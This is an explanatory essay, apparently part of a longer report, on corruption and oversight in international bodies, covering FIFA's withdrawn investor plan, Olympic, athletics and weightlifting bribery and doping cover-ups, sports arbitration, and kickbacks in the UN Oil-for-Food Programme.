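FIFA's internal checks contributed little. Lise Klaveness, the president of Norway's federation, said of oversight by elected officials, including herself, that "we have to recognize that these mechanisms have not worked well enough". Play the Game, a Danish organisation that investigates sport, gives the credit to journalists in *FIFA's latest crisis shows why sport needs independent oversight* (2026). Because of their reports, FIFA could not control how members first heard of the plan. But newspapers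 also covered the dismissals of 2017 and did not prevent them.

The members might have voted the plan down. UEFA, the Asian confederation and CONCACAF have 136 of the 211 votes between them, so if every association had followed its confederation, the plan would have lost by 136 to 75. But associations don't always do so. Qatar publicly backed Infantino and then quarrelled with the head of Asian football over the joint letter, and Mexico also supported him. With Europe solidly opposed, Infantino needed 31 of the 81 associations in the Asian confederation and CONCACAF, plus all 75 in the remaining confederations. That was difficult but possible, because each association was being offered up to $40 million.

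Because of the boycott, Infantino could have won the vote and still had little to sell. Bernd Neuendorf, the president of the German association, argued that no investor would put money into the company if UEFA stayed out. A World Cup without France, Spain, England and Germany would be worth far less to broadcasters. Infantino's remark that the plan would end "regardless of the level of support" fits this explanation, though he may also have said it to avoid admitting that he would lose. Cordeiro's resignation and Lamour's statement came so soon after the boycott vote that nobody can separate their effect from the boycott's.

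UEFA could also threaten to play elsewhere. The three confederations held early talks about competitions of their own, and The Irish Times' *Uefa and Concacaf discuss joint Nations League in latest challenge to Fifa* (2026) reported draft plans for a league shared by European and North American teams. The matches would use dates already set aside for national teams, so it was unclear whether they would need FIFA's approval. EU law had made such threats more credible. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that FIFA and UEFA could not require new competitions to get their approval unless they had clear and objective criteria for granting it. *Conditional autonomy in global football* (Xu, 2026) examines how EU competition law and American prosecutions have reshaped FIFA's autonomy.

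On 27 August UEFA suspended the boycott after FIFA confirmed in writing that it had "irrevocably and permanently withdrawn" the plan. By then UEFA had obtained everything it had asked for on 30 July, but Infantino was still president.

### Who will win in March

A boycott can make a plan worthless, but to remove Infantino, his opponents would have to outvote the other associations. Three people have applied to stand in the election in Rabat on 18 March 2027: Infantino, Philippe Diallo of the French federation and Kohzo Tashima, a former head of Japan's. FIFA's electoral committee still has to check that they are eligible. If all three stand, a candidate will need two-thirds of the votes to win in the first round. Diallo has UEFA's support, and both challengers promise better governance.

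The alliance against Infantino has already weakened. In October the Asian confederation reaffirmed its support for him, two months after its president had signed the letter accusing Infantino of deception. The African confederation, which has 54 votes, has supported him throughout. Its president, Patrice Motsepe, explained in August that Infantino is "loyal to Africa."

Infantino's opponents have also started to discuss payments to the associations. UEFA said in August that it would explore paying them part of FIFA's reserves, provided that FIFA's finances stayed sound. By late September Infantino was reviewing a proposal from other football officials to pay out at least $2.1 billion, about $10 million per association. The opponents can argue that this money already belongs to the members and involves no investors. But a challenger who wants to end patronage needs support from the same voters,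 which is hard to win while offering them less.

### Powerful members as a check

Many global bodies have members that could do what UEFA did. The United States can withhold its UN dues, and it has weakened the Seabed Authority by acting without it. An AI authority would depend even more on two members, the United States and China.

But powerful members use this check for their own purposes. UEFA earns its money from European competitions and has long fought FIFA over the game's wealth. The plan would have given FIFA more money to spend and made poorer associations even more dependent on it. In *FIFA's plan to raise billions from investors is sparking a backlash* (Garfinkle, 2026), an insider said Europe was angry because the plan could change football's balance of power. UEFA denies that it wants more power within FIFA.

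UEFA's record suggests that self-interest determines at least when it acts. Infantino dropped two earlier plans that also met strong opposition in football, a 2018 offer of $25 billion from the Japanese company SoftBank for new competitions and a 2021 proposal to hold the World Cup every two years. Both threatened existing tournaments. When FIFA replaced the heads of its ethics and governance committees in 2017, the European associations did not threaten to leave, although the change weakened oversight more than either plan. UEFA also judged its own leaders poorly, since Platini was its president when FIFA banned him.

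A boycott would also have hurt players who had no part in the dispute, starting with those at the women's under-20 World Cup in September. Members can threaten a boycott over a $20 billion sale, but hardly over a suspicious building contract or a biased appointment. Small associations lack even that leverage, because a World Cup loses little if Montserrat doesn't take part.

Play the Game wants a permanent body to do this work instead. Its proposal, ClearingSport, would set minimum standards for how federations govern themselves and create a global regulator to monitor and enforce them. The body would also strengthen investigations, protect whistleblowers and provide fairer ways to settle disputes. Governments and sports organisations would help set it up, but neither would control it. Athletes, campaigners and law enforcement specialists would share in its decisions, and sports bodies, governments,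 sponsors and broadcasters would fund it.

Such a body would fix the weakness that the 2017 dismissals exposed, because FIFA's council could not replace the body's investigators. It might also have given Lamour and his colleagues somewhere to take their objections before the announcement. But it would be another global authority with its own funders, and somebody would have to oversee it. It would also need a way to make federations join. Their leaders have little reason to invite an outside investigator, and the associations that elect them depend on the money those leaders distribute. Governments have more leverage, since a World Cup needs visas, police and usually public money. A few of the richest governments could refuse to host tournaments for any federation that stayed out.

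## Bribery and cover-ups in the Olympic movement, athletics and weightlifting

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) is a private association under Swiss law, like FIFA, but national federations don't elect its leaders. It has about a hundred individual members, who choose new members themselves. They decide which sports belong in the Olympic Games, and for decades they picked the host cities by secret ballot. The federations that run athletics and weightlifting are separate bodies, though weightlifting in particular depends heavily on its place in the Games. All three organisations have had bribery scandals since 1998.

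### The Salt Lake City bid

In 1991 Salt Lake City lost the 1998 Winter Games to Nagano by four votes. Over the next four years, during the city's successful bid for the 2002 Games, a team led by the businessman Tom Welch gave 14 IOC members close to $400,000 in improper benefits, according to an IOC inquiry reported in Sports Illustrated's *Breaking Point* (1999).

Much of the money paid for education. According to Olympedia's *Olympic Bribery Scandal*, 13 people received scholarship help, at least six of them close relatives of IOC members. Sonia Essomba, the daughter of Cameroon's member, received $108,350 for her studies in Washington. Other members or their families got cash, travel, medical care or help with business.

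Play the Game's *A Mafia-Like System* says that a local weekly reported on the scholarships in September 1997, but neither the IOC nor the public authorities reacted. The scandal began in November 1998, when a Utah television station obtained a letter about Essomba's fees. In December Marc Hodler, a Swiss who was the IOC's longest-serving member, told reporters that 5 to 7 per cent of members took or solicited bribes. The IOC, the Salt Lake organisers, the US Olympic Committee and the FBI each began an inquiry.

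Four IOC members resigned. On 17 March 1999 the IOC expelled six more, the first it had ever expelled for corruption. Expulsion needed 61 of the 91 votes present. The Los Angeles Times' *IOC Expels Six Members Linked to Bribery Scandal* lists what investigators said each had received:

| Member | Benefits to him or his family | Votes to expel |
|---|---|---|
| Jean-Claude Ganga, Republic of Congo | $270,000 in cash, travel, medical care and gifts, plus a $60,000 profit on land | 88 |
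| Zein Abdel Gadir, Sudan | $17,000 to his son, plus cash in a French bank account | 86 |
| Sergio Santander, Chile | $10,000 for his campaign to become a mayor | 76 |
| Agustin Arroyo, Ecuador | Almost $21,000 | 72 |
| Lamine Keita, Mali | More than $97,000 for his son's studies | 72 |
| Paul Wallwork, Samoa | More than $67,000 in travel, plus a $30,000 loan, later repaid | 67 |

These benefits come to about $480,000 even without the land profit, the loan and the French account, so the inquiry's first total of $400,000 for 14 members was too low.

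All six expelled members came from developing countries, while members from Australia, Russia and South Korea were among ten who received only warnings. Santander complained that "the little countries are being made to pay". Richard Pound, the Canadian lawyer who led the IOC's inquiry, said the expelled members had accepted more valuable gifts. On the same day, the IOC's members gave their president, Juan Antonio Samaranch, a vote of confidence by 86 to 2.

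American prosecutors charged the bid's leaders, Welch and his deputy, Dave Johnson, with 15 counts in a bribery case, but the judge acquitted both men in December 2003, according to EBSCO's *Salt Lake City Olympics bid scandal*. The two men said they had only done what rival cities did. This convenient defence had some support. Japanese media reported that Nagano had spent an average of $22,000 on each of 62 visiting IOC members, and the Nagano committee said it had destroyed its records.

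### Pressure from sponsors and Congress

Sponsors' confidence was already slipping when the head of the Salt Lake organising committee resigned on 8 January 1999, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2024). After the March expulsions, sponsors were "still waiting" for the IOC to clean up, according to a CBS reporter quoted in Sports Business Daily (1999). The Canadian Encyclopedia's *IOC Promises Reforms* quotes a critic who thought the IOC had "done the minimum necessary to placate their sponsors".

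The US Congress could threaten the IOC's American income, although it could not replace the leaders of a Swiss association. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Gives IOC a Chance* (1999) reported that in April 1999 senators considered limiting the IOC's tax exemption, cutting its sponsors' tax deductions and redirecting millions of dollars in television money from the IOC to the US Olympic Committee. Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman, introduced a bill to stop American businesses from funding the IOC until it adopted reforms proposed by a commission under former senator George Mitchell, but the bill never left committee.

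In December 1999 the IOC adopted all 50 reforms its own commission had recommended. Members would serve eight-year terms and retire at 70. Active athletes and the heads of federations and national committees would get seats. The IOC would publish more about its finances, and members would no longer visit bidding cities. CBS News' *IOC Makes Sweeping Changes* reported that several members resented the ban on visits because it implied they could not be trusted.

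Samaranch delayed his appearance before a House committee until after that vote. One congressman still told him to resign, but Mitchell said the IOC had in some respects gone further than his commission had asked. Sponsors, Congress, journalists and the FBI all pressured the IOC in the same year, so it's hard to tell which mattered most. Its members probably wouldn't have given up their trips if there had been no outside pressure.

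The reforms improved how the IOC was run. Pielke cites a scorecard by two scholars that found notable progress between 1998 and 2012. But according to Play the Game, the new Ethics Commission never became operationally independent of the IOC's leadership.

### Rio and Tokyo

The ban on visits did not cover payments through middlemen. In 2009 the IOC chose Rio de Janeiro to host the 2016 Games. Sérgio Cabral, then governor of Rio de Janeiro state, later testified that Carlos Nuzman, the head of Brazil's Olympic committee, had told him that Lamine Diack could deliver five or six votes for $1.5 million. Diack, a Senegalese official, was an IOC member and president of athletics' world governing body. Cabral said that he arranged the money and that Diack's son, Papa Massata, later received another $500,000 to secure three more votes.

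In November 2021 a Brazilian judge sentenced Nuzman to 30 years and 11 months in prison for corruption, money laundering and tax evasion. The verdict was open to appeal, and Cabral was a compromised witness, already serving long sentences for corruption. If his account is right, a vote cost $250,000 to $300,000. Salt Lake City had spent about $29,000 per member, according to the inquiry's first figures.

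Tokyo's successful bid for the 2020 Games also led investigators to the Diacks. The bid committee had paid about $2 million to Black Tidings, a small Singapore consultancy linked to Papa Massata Diack. French magistrates put the head of Japan's Olympic committee, Tsunekazu Takeda, under formal investigation for suspected bribery. He denied wrongdoing, said the payments were for genuine consultancy work, and stepped down in 2019. The evidence of bribery is weaker than for Rio, where a witness described buying the votes.

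In both contests, about a hundred people voted in secret on a decision worth billions of dollars, as they had for Salt Lake City. The IOC changed that system in 2019. A commission now talks to interested cities, the executive board proposes a preferred one, and the members usually approve it. Salt Lake City became the preferred candidate for the 2034 Winter Games this way, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2023). A city now gains little by bribing dozens of ordinary members and would gain more by corrupting the few people who choose the preferred candidate, whose decision-making is less visible to outsiders.

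### Athletics: paying to hide a doping case

Lamine Diack led the International Association of Athletics Federations (IAAF), now called World Athletics, from 1999 to 2015. By 2011 its scientists were using the new biological passport, which tracks an athlete's blood over time, to detect signs of doping. When it flagged many Russian athletes, federation officials had to notify them and open cases, so anyone who controlled that step could take bribes to delay it.

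Liliya Shobukhova, a Russian marathon runner, said she paid €450,000 to keep her case hidden and then ran at the 2012 London Olympics. She was banned anyway in 2014, and €300,000 of her money was returned through Black Tidings. The German broadcaster ARD reported her story that December. The refund left a bank record connecting the scheme to the president's son.

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sets the doping rules for most sports, then appointed a commission to investigate. Pound led it, and its members included Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor. The commission exposed widespread doping in Russian athletics and corruption inside the IAAF. French police detained Diack in November 2015.

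In September 2020 a Paris court convicted Diack of corruption and breach of trust for his part in a scheme that took more than €3 million from Russian athletes who wanted to avoid bans. The court sentenced him to four years in prison, two of them suspended, and fined him €500,000. His son, whom Senegal would not extradite, was sentenced in his absence to five years. Diack had admitted slowing down the Russian cases, but said he did it to save the federation's finances. Moscow was about to host the 2013 world championships, and a Russian state bank was a sponsor. Diack died in 2021 without serving the sentence in prison.

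Even on Diack's own account, the system had failed, because the president could trade doping cases for sponsorship without taking a bribe. His successor, Sebastian Coe, therefore took decisions on doping cases away from the president. Since April 2017 the Athletics Integrity Unit, which has its own board, has run drug testing at international level, investigated corruption and brought charges. The president has no say over whom it charges.

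The unit has been willing to bring cases against stars and federations. Its case against Christian Coleman, an American who was then the 100 metres world champion, led to a ban for missed drug tests. It also charged senior Russian officials who had used forged documents to help a high jumper explain his missed tests, and World Athletics fined the Russian federation $10 million. In 2025 the unit banned Ruth Chepngetich of Kenya, the women's marathon record holder, for three years. Diack's IAAF had protected athletes of this rank. However, it is hard to tell from the number of bans how many dopers the unit misses. World Athletics also still provides most of the unit's money.

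### Weightlifting's missing cash

Tamás Aján, a Hungarian, helped run the International Weightlifting Federation for 44 years, first as general secretary and from 2000 as president. In January 2020 ARD broadcast a documentary accusing him of corruption. The federation's board suspended him for 90 days and hired McLaren to investigate. Investigators who arrived unannounced at the Budapest office in March found that Aján was still running it and that the acting president had received a key only the day before. Aján resigned in April but denies wrongdoing.

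The McLaren Independent Weightlifting Investigation's *Independent Investigator Report to the Oversight and Integrity Commission* (2020) describes a federation that operated largely in cash. Countries whose lifters failed drug tests paid fines, often in cash and almost always to Aján himself. On one trip in March 2014, he issued receipts for $444,675. He also withdrew large sums from the federation's accounts, usually before big competitions or congresses.

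To find out how much was missing, McLaren's team compared the cash that should have been available between 2009 and 2019 with its recorded uses:

| | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Fees and fines collected in cash | 6,156,733 |
| Cash withdrawn from banks | 21,700,217 |
| **Total available** | **27,856,950** |
| Expenses recorded as paid in cash | 11,040,438 |
| Cash deposited in banks | 6,412,584 |
| **Total explained** | **17,453,022** |
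| **Unaccounted for** | **10,403,928** |

Aján may have spent some of the $10.4 million on legitimate costs without recording them, so not all of it was necessarily stolen. The total could also change, because the federation never handed over the statements for one hidden account, and those it supplied for a Swiss account were mostly useless. Its outside auditor, KPMG, refused a second interview unless the investigators signed terms that would have made its answers unusable.

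Few people inside the sport helped. The investigators contacted the heads of 20 national federations, but only four replied, and only one of those provided much of value. One active athlete spoke to the investigators.

### How to check a secret ballot

Each national federation has one vote in the weightlifting elections, as at FIFA. McLaren's team found that Aján's allies had bought votes in 2013 and 2017 for $5,000 to $30,000 each. Aján's vote brokers gave delegates a slip of paper with crosses next to the names to vote for. Because the ballot was secret, they also told delegates to photograph their ballots as proof. Some delegates took the money and cheated by using erasable ink or asking for a second ballot paper after taking the picture, so in 2017 voters had to use an ink stamp.

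That year the brokers also kept the paid delegates in a separate hotel until the morning of the vote, so that nobody could win them back. After the vote, witnesses saw delegates queuing in a corridor for their cash. At an earlier election a broker had knocked on the wrong door and handed $30,000 to the head of Bahrain's Olympic committee, who was not part of the scheme.

The evidence came from witnesses, many of them anonymous, and from files on the federation's computers. The slips matched the published results for the top eight posts. Bank records show that Aján had $218,000 in cash available at the 2017 congress. At $5,000 each, that could have bought the votes of 43 of the federation's 192 members, though some of it paid for ordinary congress expenses.

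Aján could also decide who was allowed to vote. Under the rules, only federations that had paid their dues by the end of March could take part. In 2009, 129 received voting rights, although the accounts showed that only 90 had paid anything that year. The federation's ethics code did not make buying votes an offence.

### Positive tests in a drawer

The investigators found about 40 positive tests that the federation had never dealt with, including some from gold and silver medallists. The federation waited months to tell 18 lifters from Azerbaijan that they had failed, and they went on competing. One of them, Valentin Hristov, failed tests in April and June 2013 and won a gold medal in Baku that December. His notification letter was dated November 2013, but the computer file had a creation date in January 2014.

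The International Testing Agency, which runs drug testing for federations that hire it, took over the old cases. Its *Final Report* (2021) covers about 146 of them, including 29 that the agency could no longer prosecute because too much time had passed or someone had destroyed the evidence. The agency also authenticated a letter in which Aján told the Azerbaijani federation that "the knot tightens around my neck" and asked it to destroy the message.

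The agency found a similar cover-up at the London Olympics. Roxana Cocos of Romania had failed a steroid test and swapped her urine samples, and the federation had suspended her twice. Aján told Nicu Vlad, the head of Romanian weightlifting, to withdraw her to avoid a scandal. She competed anyway and won silver, and the agency concluded that both men had knowingly let her compete. She lost the medal years later, after a retest of her old sample.

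McLaren rejected some of the accusations. He found no evidence of tampering by the Hungarian agency that collected many of the samples. He thought Aján had encouraged exaggerated rumours about his control over testing because they made people afraid of him.

In June 2022 the Court of Arbitration for Sport banned Aján and Vlad for life for their part in the doping cover-ups. The decision could be appealed to another division of the same court. The bans did not deal with the missing money or the bought elections.

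### The threat of losing the Olympics

The IOC had threatened to drop weightlifting as early as 1988, after a string of positive tests at the Seoul Games. It threatened again around 2016, when new tests on stored samples from Beijing and London caught nearly 60 lifters. The federation responded by setting up a reform commission in 2017, but Aján bought his last election that same year. The federation also handed its testing to the International Testing Agency in 2019. But the IOC's pressure was about doping, and outsourcing the tests left the president in control of the cash and the votes.

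After McLaren's report, the IOC added governance to its demands. In December 2021 it left weightlifting off the first list of sports for Los Angeles 2028 and told the federation to show it had reformed. The federation's members elected a new board in June 2022, and in October 2023 the IOC restored the sport, citing progress on governance and doping, according to the International Weightlifting Federation's *Weightlifting confirmed on the programme of the Olympic Games Los Angeles 2028*.

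Boxing shows that such a threat can be credible, which gives other federations good reason to comply. The IOC withdrew recognition from the International Boxing Association in 2023 over its failure to reform, ran the boxing at the Paris Games itself, and then recognised a new federation (RNZ, 2025).

The harm fell largely on athletes. The number of Olympic places for lifters dropped from 260 in 2016 to 196 in Tokyo and 120 in Paris, according to BarBend, and will stay at 120 in 2028. Some of those who missed out had never doped, and none had sold a vote at a congress. The threat also works only on sports that need the Olympics, and football doesn't need them because it has its own World Cup.

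### Sport as its own judge

Aján sat on WADA's board until 2018, while WADA was repeatedly asking his federation about unresolved doping cases. He was also a member of the IOC until he resigned in March 2020. His resignation put him beyond the reach of the IOC's ethics commission, according to the Sports Integrity Initiative. The American anti-doping agency, USADA, called for WADA to remove "the foxes from guarding the henhouse".

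The same criticism applies to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), the private tribunal in Lausanne that hears most international sports disputes. The IOC set it up in 1984. A separate council has run it since 1994, but sports bodies appoint most of the council's members, who choose the rest. The council also decides who is on the list of arbitrators. In a typical appeal, each side picks one arbitrator from that list, and a senior CAS official picks the third. The loser can appeal to Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, which can overturn a ruling only on narrow grounds.

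Federations make athletes accept CAS as a condition of competing. One practical reason is that if athletes could go to courts at home, one country's judges might lift a doping ban that another country's would uphold, and rivals would compete under different rules. CAS will also punish powerful officials, as its bans on Aján show. But federations appear before it repeatedly and help choose the people who run it, while most athletes appear only once.

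European judges have tightened their supervision of sports arbitration without rejecting it. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights ruled, in a case brought by the German speed skater Claudia Pechstein, that CAS was independent enough but should have given her a public hearing. In July 2025 it found that the Swiss court had not been rigorous enough in examining the South African runner Caster Semenya's challenge to rules that required her to lower her testosterone.

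The EU's highest court went further on 1 August 2025, in a case about the Belgian football club RFC Seraing. The club had sold a share of the economic rights in some of its players to a Maltese investment company. FIFA forbids such deals, so it fined the club and banned it from registering new players for several transfer windows. CAS and the Swiss court upheld the penalties. When Seraing argued in Belgium that FIFA's rule broke EU law, two courts there ruled that the CAS award was final.

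The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Football* (2025), a press release on the ruling, explains why that was wrong. Federations generally impose arbitration on clubs and athletes, and a Swiss court can't ask the EU court how to interpret EU law. National courts in the EU must therefore be able to examine in depth whether a CAS award complies with the EU's fundamental rules, including those on competition and free movement. They must also be able to grant temporary relief, award damages and order a federation to stop breaking the law. They must ignore any federation rules that prevent this.

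The ruling did not abolish compulsory arbitration, and the judges accepted that it could be legitimate, as the law firm White & Case's *Court of Justice of the European Union delivers ruling* notes. The ruling also did not decide whether FIFA's ban on such investments was lawful, and it applies only to disputes about sport as an economic activity in the EU. Wolters Kluwer's *The CJEU’s Judgment in RFC Seraing v. FIFA* objects that the ruling weakens the finality and independence of sports awards, since a case that CAS has settled can now start again in a national court. That is a real problem for a federation that needs one answer worldwide, but clubs and athletes never freely agreed to give up their right to go to court.

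Better courts help most when someone has the evidence to prove a case. The candidates who lost to Aján suspected he had bought the votes, but the proof was on the federation's computers. Investigators could copy their contents only after he had lost control of the board.

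## The UN Oil-for-Food Programme in Iraq

From December 1996 to March 2003, Iraq sold $64 billion of oil under UN supervision to pay for food, medicine and other civilian goods while most of its other trade was under sanctions. Saddam Hussein's government illegally collected about $1.8 billion from its customers and suppliers, and earned far more by smuggling oil outside the programme. As in weightlifting, much of the proof came out only after the man in charge had lost power, when investigators found it in the files of the Iraqi ministries that had collected the money.

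### How the programme worked

The Security Council banned most trade with Iraq in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. By 1995 the average Iraqi's food supply had fallen below 2,000 calories a day. The Council wanted to feed people without giving Saddam Hussein money for weapons, so it let Iraq sell oil if buyers paid into a UN-controlled account at BNP, a French bank. More than half of the money was spent on goods for central and southern Iraq, where the government distributed them. UN agencies spent another 13 per cent in the Kurdish north. At least a quarter went to victims of the war over Kuwait, and the UN kept 2.2 per cent for its own costs.

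Iraq chose its own customers and, outside the north, its own suppliers. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005) describes how the UN tried to keep prices fair. Every month, independent experts called oil overseers negotiated a price formula with Iraq's state oil company. The Security Council's sanctions committee then had to approve it. Customs experts in the UN secretariat's Office of the Iraq Programme reviewed import contracts and passed them to the same committee, which could object. In later years the office could approve many of them itself.

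The sanctions committee had one diplomat from each of the Council's 15 members and decided by consensus, so any member could block a decision. The customs experts were understaffed and, as their own office recognised, did not know the commodity markets well. The number of contracts grew from hundreds to about 4,000, but the team did not grow to match.

The programme still did much of what the Council wanted. Food supplies rose to between 2,500 and 3,000 calories per person a day, which probably met most people's needs, although diets remained poor in vitamins and minerals.

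### Taking money out of an oil cargo

At first Iraq used its choice of customers to buy influence. Russian companies received almost a third of the oil, and French companies came second. Iraq also gave politicians, journalists and campaigners who opposed the sanctions "allocations", or rights to buy oil, which they sold to traders for a commission. Heaton's *Oil for What?* (2005) found that countries with seats on the Security Council received more of the underpriced contracts, much as they receive more American aid. Heaton cautioned that nobody may ever prove that Iraq was trading oil for votes.

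In the autumn of 2000 Iraq began to demand cash as well, in the form of a surcharge of 10 cents a barrel paid directly to the government. It then tried to raise the surcharge to 50 cents. Many buyers refused and exports collapsed, which cost the programme more than $2 billion in three months. Iraq settled for 25 to 30 cents.

No trader would pay a surcharge on oil that already cost the full market price, so Iraq had to get the UN to accept a lower price. In April 2001, Iraq's Basrah Light crude cost over $4 a barrel less than Mars, a similar American crude. After the UN changed how it set prices, the gap narrowed to as little as $1 to $2.

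Suppose a tanker carries 1 million barrels that April, Mars costs $24 a barrel, and Basrah Light would normally cost $1.50 less. A fair price is then $22.50 a barrel, but the official price is only $20.

| | Per barrel | Whole cargo |
|---|---|---|
| Fair price | $22.50 | $22.5 million |
| Official price, paid into the UN account | $20.00 | $20.0 million |
| **Discount** | **$2.50** | **$2.5 million** |
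| Surcharge to the Iraqi government | $0.30 | $0.3 million |
| Commission to the holder of the allocation | $0.10 | $0.1 million |
| Left for traders and middlemen | $2.10 | $2.1 million |

The UN account loses $2.5 million so that the government can collect $300,000. This made sense for Saddam because he could spend the surcharge freely, unlike the money in the account.

Most surcharges went to bank accounts in Jordan and Lebanon. Iraqi embassies collected $61 million, including $53 million through the embassy in Moscow. According to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005), four traders (Bayoil, Taurus, Glencore and Vitol) financed over 60 per cent of the oil exported during the crisis over the 50-cent demand. They bought mostly through little-known intermediary companies, and all four denied knowingly paying surcharges.

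BNP held the UN's account, and it and its affiliates issued about three-quarters of the letters of credit that paid for the oil, so it often knew who was behind an intermediary. But it owed those clients confidentiality, and it did not tell the UN. Some of its customers paid more than $10 million in surcharges from their BNP accounts. The inquiry found no evidence that the bank knew of or approved these payments.

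The oil overseers warned the sanctions committee about the surcharges, but Russia said there was no proof and the members could not agree on a remedy. In October 2001 the United States and Britain began withholding approval of each price until after the oil had been loaded, when its market value was known. China and Russia objected but could not force earlier approval, because the consensus rule that had prevented a remedy also required every member to approve each price. Buyers could no longer count on a discount large enough to cover the surcharge. Many stopped buying, and in September 2002 Iraq gave up the surcharge.

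### Estimating bribes from oil prices

*Did Iraq Cheat the United Nations?* (Hsieh and Moretti, 2006) estimated the bribes without access to Iraq's records, by comparing the price of Iraqi oil with that of close substitutes before and during the programme. If Iraqi oil had cost 50 cents less than a substitute before the programme and $1.50 less during it, the extra dollar would count as underpricing. Multiplying that by the number of barrels sold gives the total discount. Hsieh and Moretti then had to assume how much of the discount buyers passed back to Iraq. Their central estimate was $1.3 billion in bribes, or 2 per cent of oil revenue.

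This is nearly six times the $229 million in surcharges that the inquiry found. The inquiry's figure is the more reliable measure of the cash that reached the Iraqi government, because Iraq's oil company kept a database of what each buyer owed and had paid. Other records, mostly from banks and embassies, confirmed all but $3 million of the payments. Hsieh and Moretti could estimate the discount but could not tell who kept it. In the tanker example, traders and middlemen kept 84 per cent.

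Some of the discount may also have been innocent. Buyers faced a programme that the Council renewed only six months at a time, and the quality of Iraqi oil reportedly declined. A comparison with prices before the programme would not remove those effects. But these effects don't easily explain why the discount widened when the surcharges began and narrowed when the UN changed its pricing. The two studies are therefore reasonably consistent if Iraq gave away much more than it got back. The inquiry thought most of the underpricing was probably meant to give traders a profit.

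### Taking money out of an import contract

Iraq made much more from imports. In 1999 it began charging suppliers for transport from the port of Umm Qasr, at rates far above the real cost. From August 2000 it also demanded an "after-sales-service fee", usually 10 per cent of the price, for which it provided no service. Suppliers added the fee to the contract price, so the money for the bribe came from the UN account.

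The inquiry's price comparison for one bulk commodity shows how this worked. In the second half of 2000, the market price plus freight came to $106 a ton, but the programme paid an average of $172. For a contract of 10,000 tons:

- A fair price would have been $1.06 million, but the UN account paid $1.72 million.
- If that included a 10 per cent fee, the supplier and the ministry had first agreed on about $1.56 million, and the supplier sent the other $156,000 to an account that Iraq controlled.
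- That leaves about $504,000 of overpayment that the fee doesn't explain.

Some of the remainder may have covered transport charges and the trouble of doing business with Iraq. In the programme's first five phases, before either fee existed, the same commodity cost 4 to 23 per cent more than expected. By late 2000 it cost 62 per cent more than expected, and later it cost more than twice the expected price, which the inquiry thought was more than the fees required.

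Such overpricing was harder to spot than underpriced oil, because many of the imports had no standard market price. But the sanctions committee also missed clear warnings. In April 2001 Britain identified 15 contracts with suspicious clauses, and all but one went through. In 2001 and 2002 the secretariat sent the committee at least 70 reports that questioned prices, and members appear to have held up only one of those contracts for that reason.

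The total for after-sales fees is less certain than the total for surcharges. Investigators had records of the fees Iraq charged on contracts worth $5.9 billion, and applied the average rate to another $7.9 billion. They assumed that Iraq collected about 84 per cent of what it charged, because it had collected that share where they could check. They found payment records for less than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion they estimated. A CIA investigation in 2004 put kickbacks and surcharges together at $1.7 billion, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, but the investigation drew on some of the same Iraqi records.

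### The smuggling that Council members knew about

Iraq earned most of its illicit income outside the programme, by selling oil to its neighbours in breach of sanctions.

| Source of income, 1997–2003 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Surcharges on oil | $0.2 billion |
| After-sales-service fees | $1.0 billion |
| Transport fees | $0.5 billion |
| **Total from the programme** | **$1.8 billion** |
| Oil sold to Jordan | $3.4 billion |
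| Oil sold to Syria | $3.1 billion |
| Oil sold to Turkey | $0.8 billion |
| Other smuggling | $1.1 billion |
| **Total from smuggling** | **$8.4 billion** |

The two totals measure different things. The smuggling figure is the full value of the oil. Iraq received only $3.2 billion of that in cash and most of the rest in goods. Critics who added everything together and called the result UN corruption blamed the programme for trade that its inspectors had no authority to examine.

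The Security Council did have that authority, and its members knew what was happening. In 1991, before the programme existed, Jordan told the sanctions committee that it was importing Iraqi oil, and the committee "took note". When Turkey asked for permission in 1996, the committee put off the question for years and then dropped it from the agenda. The United States tolerated Iraq's trade with Jordan and Turkey, its allies, but objected to the trade with Syria. Russia and France were reluctant to act against Syria. After Iraq reopened a pipeline to Syria in November 2000, the committee could not even agree to send a letter asking about it. In 2002 Syria joined the Security Council and therefore the committee, where it could block any inquiry into its own conduct.

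Sanctions had badly hurt the economies of Iraq's neighbours, and governments that wanted the sanctions to last needed the neighbours' cooperation. These were reasons to be lenient, but the Council could have brought the neighbours' trade with Iraq into the programme, which would have put the proceeds under UN control. Britain and the Netherlands tried to do this for Turkey's trade in 1999. Britain and the United States tried to do it for all of Iraq's border trade in 2001, but China, France and Russia opposed them.

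### The Volcker inquiry

In April 2004, as allegations spread, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed the Independent Inquiry Committee. Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, led it with Richard Goldstone, a South African judge, and Mark Pieth, a Swiss professor of criminal law. The committee had more than 75 staff, interviewed over 1,100 people, companies and governments, and collected 12 million pages of documents.

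Annan chose the people who would judge him, but the Security Council unanimously endorsed the inquiry, and Annan agreed in advance that its reports would be public. He also ordered UN staff to cooperate or face discipline. The inquiry couldn't compel anyone outside the UN to give evidence. Russia and China withheld important information, parts of the American government refused to help, and Saybolt, the Dutch company that inspected the oil exports, would not let investigators interview its inspectors.

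The inquiry linked illicit payments to the contracts of 139 of the 248 companies that bought oil and 2,253 of the 3,614 that sold goods. The companies and individuals that paid kickbacks came from 66 countries, according to Dawn. A company linked to such payments was not necessarily guilty, because an agent or a later buyer could have paid without its knowledge. When confronted by investigators, some suppliers said their agents had acted without permission or that they had thought the fees were legitimate, while others disputed the evidence. A few admitted paying and said it was a cost of doing business with Iraq.

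### The programme's director

Annan had put Benon Sevan, a long-serving UN official from Cyprus, in charge of the Office of the Iraq Programme in 1997. The inquiry concluded that Sevan had secretly asked Iraq for oil allocations on behalf of a small trading company. Part of the profit reached him through a Swiss account belonging to Fred Nadler, the brother-in-law of the previous Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali. Investigators traced about $147,000 in cash to Sevan. He denied taking any bribe, saying the money was a gift from his aunt and the UN was making him a scapegoat.

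Sevan also seriously harmed the programme through his management. His office received letters naming companies, bank accounts and sums paid in kickbacks, but he withheld this evidence from the sanctions committee. He refused requests from the UN's investigators for money and staff, which he could do because programme managers controlled the budgets for investigating their own programmes. The inquiry did not show that he did any of this in return for oil, but he was secretly taking favours from Iraq and so had a strong reason to avoid confronting it.

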